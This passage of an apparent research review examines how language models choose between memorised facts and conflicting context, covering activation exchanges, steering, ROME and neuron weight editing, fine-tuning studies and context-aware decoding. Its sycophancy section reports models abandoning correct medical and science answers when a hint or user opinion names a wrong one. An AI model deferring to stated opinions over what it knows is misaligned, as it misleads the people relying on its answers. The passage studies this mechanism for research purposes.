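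The numerator adds the effects of two exchanges, but the denominator contains the gap only once. Suppose the model follows the context on 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones. If the exchanged values carried the whole effect of authority, the two groups' rates would swap. Each would move by 76 points, and the gap closure would be $(76+76)/76 = 2$. A gap closure of 1 means the two rates have become equal.

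Shih and colleagues report a gap closure of 0.68 in Qwen, 0.56 in Llama and 0.30 in OLMo, which they describe as the share of the authority-induced shift that the exchange reproduces. By their formula, though, the average share per exchange is half as large, about 34%, 28% and 15%. Most of the effect of authority therefore does not pass through these eight directions.

| Model | Gap closure (95% interval) | Average share per exchange | Compared with the strongest covariance control | Compared with the best matched-spectrum control |
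|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.75) | 34% | about 7 times | 7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.64) | 28% | 2.9 times | 1.2 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.37) | 15% | 2.2 times | marginal difference |

Exchanging random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control, as it would be for the layer-16 direction. The other two controls are stricter. A covariance control is the difference between two real activations, with the part along the authority direction removed. A matched-spectrum control is a random mixture of directions, weighted towards those along which activations vary more, with the part along the authority direction also removed. In the paper's summary table, Qwen's advantage over the covariance controls is 18 times, but in the appendix the average share is 0.35 for the authority directions and at most 0.049 for the controls, a ratio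 of about 7.

According to the abstract, matched controls reproduce almost none of the shift. This is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, where the best matched-spectrum control was about five sixths as effective as the authority directions. That control may still carry authority information, because removing one direction doesn't remove everything that differs between a rumour and a definite statement. The results for Llama and OLMo therefore support the claim that naturally occurring activations at these sites influence which source the model uses, but they give little reason to single out the authority directions.

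A separate steering test in Qwen helps distinguish a switch from plain competition. The researchers added three times the average authority difference at layer 21 to 300 low-authority conflict prompts. The context answer's logit rose by an average of 5.96, and the memory answer's fell by 8.17. A vector that only strengthened copying would have raised the context answer's logit without changing the memory answer's. A fixed preference for one colour could not easily produce this result either, because the two answers differ from prompt to prompt. Both changes fit the switch formula, but the edit was larger than the usual difference. Reporting the two logits separately after the exchange of natural values would show whether the model's own variation also affects both answers.

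The experiment also leaves out prompts of equal authority. Even without words like "definitely" or "rumour", a model answers some conflict prompts from memory and others from context. A researcher could exchange values along the same directions between one prompt of each kind. If the model's choice of source followed the exchanged values, the directions would play a part in that choice more generally. Otherwise, they would only convey the effect of authority wording.

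### Adding more dimensions

One direction per layer may be too few, so Shih and colleagues tried up to four in Qwen. They estimated the directions on 36 subjects and tested them on 24 new ones, where authority changed the rate of context answers by 89 percentage points. This time they averaged the two exchanges, so a complete exchange would score 1. The score was 0.326 with one direction, 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. Most of the effect of authority seems to pass through a few dimensions at the final position in these eight layers.

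The extra dimensions failed the tests of whether they represent authority. In one control, the researchers randomly reassigned the high and low labels among prompts about the same colour 99 times, rebuilding the directions each time. The shuffled version did at least as well as the real one in all 99 cases with two dimensions, and in 66 of the 99 with four. In another control, they kept the original authority direction and replaced the second direction with random mixtures of the three added ones. The real second direction scored 0.095 below the 95th percentile of the scores from these mixtures.

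The shuffled labels may have done so well because of how the researchers chose the added directions. They first subtracted the average difference between high- and low-authority conflict prompts, then took the directions along which the remaining differences varied most. With correct labels, the subtraction removes the most consistent effect of authority. Shuffling the labels brings the average difference close to zero, so the subtraction removes very little and the effect of authority can remain as one of the largest sources of variation. If so, the shuffled directions encoded authority better than the real ones, and the control can't separate authority from other influences. Until someone tests this explanation, the results from the added directions show only that exchanging more of the activation moves the choice further.

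### Reusing a direction and transferring a value

A source switch should work for any kind of fact. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a second task that asks what objects are made of, with twelve materials as possible answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly from memory 98.8% of the time, and authority changed its rate of context answers by 56 percentage points. An exchange needs a direction and a value to insert along it, and the researchers varied where each came from.

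| Questions about | Direction from | Values from | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 0.574 |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 0.085 |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 0.684 |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 0.736 |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 0.214 |

Directions learned on colours had little effect on materials. Their effect was 0.085, compared with 0.043 for the strongest control, and the interval for the difference extended down to zero. Directions learned on materials worked better on colours, beating the strongest control by 0.199, but they still closed much less of the gap than the colour task's own directions. The two tasks also used different prompts for estimation, so the weak transfer may come from the wording as well as from the kind of fact. The weak transfer is still evidence against a single shared direction through which authority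 affects every source choice. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* reports that a direction does transfer between datasets, but that study added a vector instead of exchanging natural values, which is an easier test to pass.

Values transferred much better than directions. When the researchers kept the directions learned on materials but inserted values from colour prompts, after a linear rescaling, the gap closure was 0.684. The context answer's average probability before and after gives nearly the same result:

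| | Before | After receiving the opposite authority value |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority prompts | 0.600 | 0.349 |
| Low-authority prompts | 0.029 | 0.173 |

$$\frac{(0.173 - 0.029) + (0.600 - 0.349)}{0.600 - 0.029} = \frac{0.395}{0.571} \approx 0.69$$

After each group received the other level's values, the high-authority prompts still favoured the context answer about twice as strongly as the low-authority ones. If the inserted values had fully determined the choice, the first row would have ended at 0.029 and the second at 0.600. The exchange moved the high-authority prompts by 44% of the gap and the low-authority prompts by 25%.

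The inserted values can't have worked by carrying the donor's answer, because that answer was a colour and the question was about materials. A control that broke the link between the donor's authority and the inserted value closed only 0.077 of the gap, so the effect depended on whether the inserted value was high or low.

But the colour prompts contributed very little to this result. Their average values for high and low authority closed 0.702 of the gap, as much as values from individual prompts did. Averages from material prompts closed 0.766 without using any colour prompts. Each transferred value is a single number per layer, and the later layers apparently respond to whether it is high or low, regardless of its source. The experiment therefore shows that the directions for materials work as a graded control within the natural range, but not that the model represents authority in the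 same way for both tasks.

### When the model computes from an edited value

In the state-tracking part of their study, Shih, Winnicki and Darve applied a stricter test of whether a model uses an internal value. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after each move in a sequence. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal value of this bit at the token where the model had written it, but left the text unchanged. If the model computes from the internal value, the next state it writes should match the result of applying the next move to the edited bit.

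This happened in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same dimension in random directions. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match. They also inserted an activation from a run in which a different state came next. Under the first set of rules, the model followed its own upcoming move in 80% of cases and the other run's continuation in 20%, so it usually worked from the state the edit supplied instead of repeating the other run's answer.

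Steering could produce nearly the same behaviour without making the same edit. Under the first set of rules, a function vector gave the desired next state in 64% of cases, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the researchers had edited. Later layers may have converted the vector into the usual representation, or it may have worked by another path. The answers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

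The corresponding test for a source switch would insert one fixed value into many conflict prompts. With the value for context, the model should output purple if the text calls grass purple and orange if the text calls it orange. With the value for memory, it should output green in both cases, and the correct material when the question is about an object. The averages inserted in the material task come close to this design, but they shifted the probabilities only partway. The state-tracking model had also learned to write down its states, so the researchers knew where to edit, whereas nothing comparable marks the source choice in an ordinary prompt.

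### The null result for states and countries

Shih and colleagues also tested directions across questions about states and countries in Qwen2.5-7B. Only two of the twelve versions of these facts they built met their requirements for knowledge and for a large enough effect of authority. A direction learned on one kind of fact separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But exchanging the direction learned on the other kind of fact at any one of the 28 layers changed the rate of context answers by at most 1.4 points for countries and 3.8 for states, compared with natural shifts of 45 and 49.

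The researchers conclude that the model can represent authority without using it for the choice. However, a single-layer exchange was also weaker within the colour task. The null result would be more convincing if they had shown that a direction learned on states could shift answers about states when exchanged at one layer. The text and tables include no such positive control, only the effects of imported directions.

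In the material task, directions imported from colours closed 0.085 of the gap even with eight layers, while the task's own directions closed 0.574. Testing only the imported directions would have led to the false conclusion that the model doesn't use authority when it answers questions about materials. The same mistake is possible for states and countries, where Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges and exchanges in more dimensions remain untested. Without those tests, the result shows that a direction can transfer as a readout without transferring as a way to control answers, but it doesn't show that authority signals go unused.

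In another part of the experiment, the researchers added redundant text to the prompts without intervening on the model. This text included statements that each place is itself and instructions to output each answer unchanged. By their measure, 90–92% of the authority encoding remained, yet the effect of authority fell from 45 points to 12 for countries and from 49 to 6.5 for states. Irrelevant padding reduced it similarly. An almost unchanged signal can evidently have much less influence in a slightly different prompt. The extra text may have pushed nearly all answers towards the same source, as irrelevant text did in some of the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Authority could then have changed few answers, even if the model still used it.

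### Authority in medical questions

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a stated opinion even when it is wrong, offer a related test. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models multiple-choice medical questions, each followed by a hint that named a wrong answer and was attributed to one of four people, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it was attributed to a less senior person.

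Using the logit lens, Joswin and colleagues found that the hinted answer took a lasting lead at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They trained probes to read the correct answer from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to activations on prompts with one. For questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

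The probes can't establish that the correct answer has been erased. They were trained on questions that the model answered correctly, so in the late layers they could succeed by detecting whichever letter the model was about to give. When the model is about to give the hinted letter, such a probe outputs that letter and scores close to zero, even if the correct answer is still present in another form. A probe trained on activations with the hint would be a fairer test of erasure.

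Joswin and colleagues tested whether the authority signal was general by adding vectors at the same layer. For each question, they took the final-position activation with the physician's hint and subtracted the one without a hint. Adding this difference to the run without a hint changed 63–82% of answers to the hinted one. Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, no better than a random vector. They infer that there is no general direction for trusting a source more.

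Adding a question's own difference recreates the activation from its hinted run, at a layer where the hinted answer is already ahead, so it may transfer the finished answer. Averaging over questions mixes vectors for A, B, C and D, which cancels much of the information about any one answer. Runs without a hint are also poorly suited to finding a general trust signal, because the prompt contains no suggestion to trust.

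Their second comparison avoids this last problem. They added the average difference between the physician's and the first-year student's hints to prompts that already contained a less senior person's hint, and this again had a negligible effect. This is evidence against a general authority direction at these layers. It doesn't contradict the result for colours, where exchanging the average directions at eight layers, starting from layer 10, did have an effect.

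A later study, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the signal arrives before the layer where the hinted answer takes the lead. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B science questions with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The logit lens again showed the two answers separating only after layer 16. But when the researchers replaced the final-position activation with one from a run without the opinion, the correct answer began to recover from around layer 12. In control prompts, which had no opinion but had two answers' letters swapped, this patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

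Chen and colleagues traced this early signal to a small set of attention heads in Llama. Removing them prevented most sycophantic answers and barely changed accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Probes could recover the user's suggested answer from these heads' outputs, so the heads seem to carry the context answer itself, which belongs to $c$, rather than a general instruction to follow the context.

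When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming an alternative, a different set of heads lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of a revised one. A single switch between memory and context would lower support for memory and raise support for context together, but these heads can lower support for the original answer even when the user has offered no alternative.

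## Testing cause by editing the weights

Parameter editing changes the weights before the model reads a prompt, so unlike activation patching and steering, it affects every later prompt at every token. Activation patching copies values from another run, and those values can already contain that run's answer. A researcher who edits the weights before choosing the test prompts can't insert the right answer for each one. If the edited model then follows the context on questions about companies as well as capitals, the edit has probably changed something more general than one answer.

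A weight edit can also affect unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, which a patch at the end of a conflict prompt cannot. If editing a suspected source switch also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the edited weights probably do more than choose between memory and context. However, an edit may alter many computations at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them changed the answer.

### Changing the memory or changing the choice

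Suppose a model reads the false sentence "The capital of France is London" and, when asked for the capital, answers Paris before an edit but London after it. The edit may have changed the mechanism that chooses between memory and context so that it favours context. It may instead have rewritten the stored fact, so that the model would now answer London from memory too, or weakened the memory of Paris so much that the model would repeat almost any city stated in the context. All three edits raise the rate of context answers on this prompt.

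Asking for the capital of France without the false sentence helps to show what an edit changed. If it changed only the choice between memory and context, the model should still answer Paris. If it changed the stored fact, the model answers London, and if it weakened the memory, Paris loses probability. Questions about other countries provide a further check. Rewriting the fact about France should not change how strongly the model favours Warsaw as the capital of Poland, while changing how the model chooses between sources should also affect its answers when the context contradicts its memory about Poland.

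### Writing one fact into one matrix

A prominent method for editing a stored fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. An MLP contains two matrices. One of them, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the vector at a token into a set of neuron activations. The other, $W$, turns those activations into the MLP's output. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$, where the key is a pattern of neuron activations. To change the capital of France to Rome, a researcher takes three steps:

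1. Find the key. Run the model on "France" after 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at the subject's last token. This gives $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes "Rome" probable when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "France is a".
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

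The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, which describes how keys vary in ordinary text, from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

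so the fraction tells us how much of the edit reaches another subject. Let $k_* = (1, 1)$ and let another subject have the key $(1, 0)$. If both coordinates are equally active in ordinary text, the other subject receives half of the change. If the average square of the first coordinate is four times that of the second, the fraction falls to $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. The formula puts more of the edit where ordinary text has less activity, which limits the damage to other facts without removing it.

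The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regularity may reveal which layer someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, making one edit at a time. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the desired answer was more probable than the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, which share the original answer, the desired answer is the original one. Fine-tuning here means training a single layer further on the new fact.

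| Model | Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The last column shows why an edit's success on its own target is weak evidence. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the new fact worked perfectly on the target, but the model then also preferred the new answer for nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. ROME mostly avoided this. For example, after ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician in several wordings and still placed Robert Millikan in astronomy.

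ROME changes an association in only one direction. Changing the city a model gives for the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a researcher who wants to alter everything the model has memorised about a fact may need several edits.

### Why the best place to edit may not be where the fact is

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect at the subject's last token was at layer 15. Edits at that token generalised best at layer 18, and they took the agreement between the tracing and editing results as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

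The agreement is between averages over many facts, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the layers, and then used ROME to overwrite it at different layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

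They measured success by the share of the possible increase that the new answer achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

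One weakness of this test is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, such as scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and with other editing methods. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a known fact or making it more probable. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to produce the true answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

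Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some of them happen to. Editing a layer that doesn't store the fact can still override what the model has accumulated over several layers. The places where new weights can change the answer can therefore differ from those where tracing finds information about the fact passing through the unedited model.

If editing a head in layer 15 makes a model follow the context, that shows an edit there can change the model's choice of source, but not that the model normally makes the choice there. Hase and colleagues list questions that such a result leaves open, including whether an edit's success rises with the component's traced importance and whether an edit elsewhere would work as well. A researcher can test both by making edits of equal size at several layers, including layers where patching had no effect. If all the edits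 work equally well, the success at layer 15 adds no evidence that the model makes the choice there.

### Scaling a head is a weight edit

Some experiments that look like changes to activations are also weight edits. At position $i$, an attention head multiplies its weighted average, $z_i$, by an output matrix $O$. If a researcher multiplies the result by a constant $\alpha$,

$$\alpha\,(O z_i) = (\alpha O)\,z_i$$

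so multiplying the head's output by $\alpha$ at every token has exactly the same effect as multiplying its output matrix by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the head. Replacing its output with a fixed average amounts to setting $O$ to zero and adding a constant vector to the layer's output. The head removals in PH3 and the factor of −0.7 that Yu and colleagues applied to head 15.7 can therefore count as tests of edited weights, if the change covers every token.

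Scaling a head only at the end of the prompt doesn't change its output at earlier tokens, so later heads still receive the original information from them. A permanent edit changes that information too, so it may have a larger effect or different side effects.

No single change to the output matrix can reproduce some other interventions. Ortu and colleagues multiplied a head's attention to the false answer, a word whose position depends on the prompt. JuICE adds an output saved from an earlier run of the same prompt.

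A weight edit can reproduce the effect of adding a fixed vector to the activations. If adding $\delta u$ after layer 16 moves Llama-3.1-8B towards context, adding $\delta u$ to the constant term of that layer's MLP output does the same at every token. A researcher could use this to turn the direction that Minder and colleagues found into a permanent edit, then test how it affects prompts that don't involve a choice between memorised answers and context.

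### Strengthening neurons that respond to context

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, edited weights to make models rely more on the prompt. They looked for MLP neurons that support the context answer. For each neuron, they recorded its activation $v_q$ when the model read only the question and $v_{cq}$ when it read the context and the question. They then kept the context in the prompt, moved the neuron's activation gradually from $v_q$ to $v_{cq}$, and added up the resulting changes in the context answer's probability $P$:

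$$\text{Attr} = (v_{cq} - v_q)\int_0^1 P'\big(v_q + t\,(v_{cq} - v_q)\big)\,dt$$

Because only one neuron moves, the integral equals $P(v_{cq}) - P(v_q)$. If restoring a neuron to its question-only activation lowers the probability of the context answer from 0.40 to 0.35, its score is 0.05. The researchers estimated the integral in 20 steps. A high score means the neuron's response to the context makes the context answer more probable. The response could do this by raising $c$, the support for that answer, or by lowering $m$, the support for the memory answer.

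Shi and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each example, counted how often each neuron recurred across examples, and selected between 1 and 16 of them. They multiplied those neurons' weights by a factor between 2 and 20. They chose the number of neurons and the factor on half of the data and tested on the rest.

In the main task, the model is asked to give a proverb an unusual ending, such as ending "Long absent, soon forgotten" with "returned" in place of "forgotten". The memory answer is the usual ending, and the context answer is the requested one. The table gives the percentage of each answer before and after the edit, for models without instruction training. "Neither" is 100 minus the other two percentages. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

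| Model | Requested ending | Usual ending | Neither | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2 → 24.7 | 35.8 → 30.3 | 40.9 → 45.0 | 17.7 → 18.1 |
| Amber (7B) | 25.0 → 41.2 | 48.4 → 31.6 | 26.7 → 27.3 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 → 56.1 | 51.0 → 18.6 | 24.5 → 25.4 | 13.6 → 12.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.3 → 47.8 | 53.3 → 20.7 | 26.4 → 31.6 | 50.7 → 36.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.1 → 52.2 | 46.7 → 14.3 | 26.2 → 33.5 | 23.1 → 12.4 |

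In LLaMA-2-7B, editing at most 16 neurons moved about a third of the answers from memory to context, with almost no increase in answers that matched neither. This is close to what a switch between memory and context would do, but stronger copying would produce the same shift because the requested word appears in the prompt.

The evidence for the switch is weaker on a harder task, in which models answer multiple-choice questions accompanied by an explanation that supports a wrong option. In one of the two datasets, the edit raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's rate of context answers from 36.7% to 45.0%, but its rate of memory answers also rose, from 23.4% to 24.9%. The gain therefore came from the remaining options, whereas moving a switch towards context should have reduced the memory answers. For LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on the same dataset, context answers fell and memory answers rose, each by about one point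 or less.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the edit rarely harms general ability. That is fair for most of the nine models they tested, but LLaMA-3-8B lost 13.8 points on GSM8K and LLaMA-2-13B lost 10.8, nearly half of its original accuracy. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost 8.0 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Averaging over six benchmarks makes these losses look small, since LLaMA-3-8B's average fell by only 2.8 points. In the affected models, the selected neurons, or the later components that respond to them, must also take part in other computations. LLaMA-2-7B, which gained the most on proverbs, lost little, so following the context more often doesn't necessarily make a model worse at arithmetic.

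As a control, Shi and colleagues strengthened or erased the same number of randomly chosen neurons, repeating this ten times, and accuracy stayed close to the unedited model's. Random neurons are a weak control, like random directions. A stricter control would use neurons that matter as much for some other behaviour. Shi and colleagues also report that accuracy was much lower when they erased the selected neurons than when they strengthened them. Measuring how much the ordinary model depends on these neurons requires comparing the erased model with the unedited one.

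### Training two models that differ in one respect

Fine-tuning also changes weights, usually many more of them. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models' answers to conflict prompts before and after fine-tuning on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses.

| Model | Memory answers | Context answers |
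|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% → 18.3% | 5.3% → 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% → 21.4% | 38.9% → 71.6% |

Training can reverse a model's preference, but this result reveals little about the mechanism, because instruction training also changes how a model reads prompts and words its answers. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that post-training moved some model families towards memory. Comparing models whose training differs in only one respect is more informative.

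Kim and colleagues trained small eight-layer transformers on invented biographies of 50,000 people. When each document described a person once, the model learned to recall the facts but not to use a biography in the prompt. When documents contained two differently worded biographies of each person, the model learned both skills, first to use context and later to recall facts. When the prompt contradicted a memorised fact, this model consistently answered from the context, even though it gave the right answer a probability of 0.998 from memory alone.

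The researchers next replaced 1% of the details in the earlier of the two biographies with false ones. As training went on, the model's preference in conflicts moved from context to memory. Their explanation is that copying from the earlier biography was now right only about 99% of the time, so recall became the better strategy once it was more accurate than that. The probability of the right answer from memory was 0.997, almost the same as without the false details, so the strength of memory measured this way can't explain the change in preference. Memory could still have grown stronger without this measure showing it, because the logit can keep rising after the probability is close to 1.

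If memory and context compete, the false details may have reduced $c$. One result supports this. With 1% false details, the model's accuracy in reading facts about new people from the prompt had fallen to 31.5% by the end of training. It was 84.0% when some people appeared far more often than others, as in real text. The model trained on this uneven data preferred memory for the most frequent 5% of people and context for the rarest 5%. It sometimes followed the context about a rare person even when it could recall the right answer without that context. Both competition and a switch can explain this pattern, as they can for common and rare countries.

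Further training could change the preference again. Kim and colleagues gave pretrained models 500 more steps of training on data about 1,000 people, varying only the share of false details. Clean data reduced the preference for memory in a model that had learned from inconsistent data. Inconsistent data raised it in a model that had learned from clean data, mainly for facts the model was confident about. Because nothing else varied, these results support a causal claim about training, but they don't show which weights were responsible. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) examines the length of the context window in training, and whether informative context leads models to store less in their weights.

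Pham shows how to examine the activations of such pairs of models, although the conflicts in that study are between two memorised answers. Pham trained one copy of each model on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or employer. The other copy was trained on the same people without the contradictory versions. Pham then gave both copies the same prompt and replaced activations in the first copy with those from the second. This avoids using a second prompt, which might differ in more than the variable of interest.

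Replacing the output of the single most effective attention layer switched 21–67% of answers to the version that both copies had seen. For conflicts about real facts, the range was 14–43%. The clean copy may not be fully clean in that case, because the original model may have seen both versions before the experiment. The most effective layers were all late in the model, so the patch may have transferred an answer that had already been computed. To look for a shared mechanism, Pham also patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. This switched 5–52% of answers about invented people and 3–29% of those about real facts.

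The further-trained models from Kim and colleagues would suit this method. Two copies of one pretrained model that differ only in the share of false details in their further-training data should have similar enough activations to exchange. A researcher could study the change in source choice itself by giving both copies the same conflict prompt and patching activations between them to find where their preferences diverge.

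### Strengthening one fact and editing the switch

Testing the two hypotheses requires two separate weight edits. One strengthens a single fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. Hase and colleagues used editing methods to do this, raising the probability of answers that GPT-J had already memorised. The other edit changes the proposed switch, for instance by adding $\delta u$ to a layer's output or scaling a head's output matrix.

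The model must be able to use a strengthened fact beyond the sentence it was trained on. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on new biomedical facts. The model recalled 99.6% of them but answered only 12.4% of questions that required combining two. Copying the subject's representation from one layer to another, with the best layers chosen afterwards, raised this to 50.4%, so much of the missing knowledge was present but in the wrong layers. If strengthening a fact fails to change the model's answer in a conflict, the new memory may also not be reaching the ordinary recall process. The researcher should first confirm that Paris gains probability across several wordings of the prompt when no context contradicts it.

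With that established, the hypotheses predict the following:

| Prompt | Strengthen the fact about France | Move a source switch towards context | Strengthen copying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict about France | Paris gains support, unless a switch is fully set to context | London gains and Paris loses | London gains and Paris stays the same |
| Conflict about Poland | No change | London gains and Warsaw loses | London gains and Warsaw stays the same |
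| France, no context | Paris gains | Paris loses if the switch always acts, and stays the same if it acts only in conflicts | No change |
| False statement about France, question about Poland | No change | Warsaw loses if the switch always acts, and stays the same if it acts only in conflicts | Little change unless the model copies the wrong city |

The third row shows an ambiguity that temporary interventions can hide. In the formula $\Delta = s\,c - (1-s)\,m$, setting $s$ permanently to 1 removes the support for memory even when the prompt contains no context. If the formula is taken literally, the edited model could no longer recall that Paris is the capital of France. If it still can, either the switch acts only when there is something to choose between, or the edit has only strengthened copying. Scoring London and Paris separately in conflict prompts distinguishes these two cases.

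The most informative comparison makes both edits together. Let $c = 4$ and $m = 3$, and let strengthening the fact raise $m$ to 5. Under competition, the context edit raises $c$ to 7. Under the switch hypothesis, it moves $s$ from 0.6 to 1. The logit differences are then:

| Edits | Competition | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 |
| Stronger fact | −1 | 0.4 |
| Context edit | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

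If the mechanism is competition, the stronger fact lowers the logit difference by 2 with or without the context edit. If it is a switch, the stronger fact lowers the difference by 0.8 without the context edit and has no effect with it. The answer rate would not show this contrast, because the model answers London in both cases after the context edit.

A small effect from strengthening the fact wouldn't by itself establish a switch, because the effect would also be smaller in a conflict if context weakens recall about the same subject, as in $\Delta = c - (1-g)\,m$. But $g$ depends on the prompt, so an edit that only strengthens copying should leave this reduced effect unchanged. Real models are less regular than these formulas, and any large shift towards London might reduce the effect of a stronger memory. The researcher would therefore need a control edit that raises London's lead by the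 same amount through copying, such as changing a head that copies the false city. The switch hypothesis predicts that strengthening the fact still matters after the control edit but not after the switch edit.

None of these studies combined the two edits. Hase and colleagues strengthened facts without contradicting them in the prompt, and Shi and colleagues edited neurons that respond to context without changing the strength of any particular fact.

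## Steering the choice in use, and measuring the side effects

A weight edit applies to every later prompt, which is a drawback when memory is the better source for some questions and context for others. Methods that act while the model is producing its answer let an operator choose a setting for each prompt. Some adjust the scores of the possible next tokens, and others adjust the activations that lead to those scores.

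### Adjusting the output scores

Context-aware decoding runs the model with and without the context at every token and exaggerates the difference between the two results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, set out the rule. Applied to logits, it changes the logit difference to

$$\Delta' = (1+\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{with}} - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{without}}$$

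where $\beta$ is the strength. Suppose the model prefers Paris by 5 without the false sentence and by only 1 with it. With $\beta = 0.5$,

$$\Delta' = 1.5 \times (-1) - 0.5 \times (-5) = 1$$

so the model now answers London. If memory and context simply compete, $\Delta_{\text{with}}$ is $c - m$ and $\Delta_{\text{without}}$ is $-m$, which gives $\Delta' = (1+\beta)c - m$. On that hypothesis, the method strengthens copying and leaves recall alone.

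The operator needs the model's full output scores but not its activations. The method requires a second run for each token, and it can also make a right answer wrong when the context is correct. Suppose the right answer scores 4 higher than a rival without the context but only 1 higher with it, perhaps because the passage is long and confusing. The same rule gives $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -0.5$, so the rival comes out ahead even though the right answer scored higher in both runs.

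In Zhou and colleagues' tests, context-aware decoding raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.2% to 56.0%, but lowered it on TriviaQA, a general question-answering dataset, from 88.6% to 55.8%. AdaCAD, which adjusts the strength of the correction according to how much the output distributions with and without the context differ, scored 58.3% on NQ-Swap and 86.3% on TriviaQA. Zhou and colleagues' own method scored 65.3% and 88.0%. It uses a small classifier to predict from attention patterns whether there is a conflict, and corrects the output scores only when the classifier predicts one, so it needs access to the attention weights.

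Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, object that using a single adjustment strength assumes memory influences every token equally. CK-PLUG, another method that changes token probabilities during generation, can favour either memory or context.

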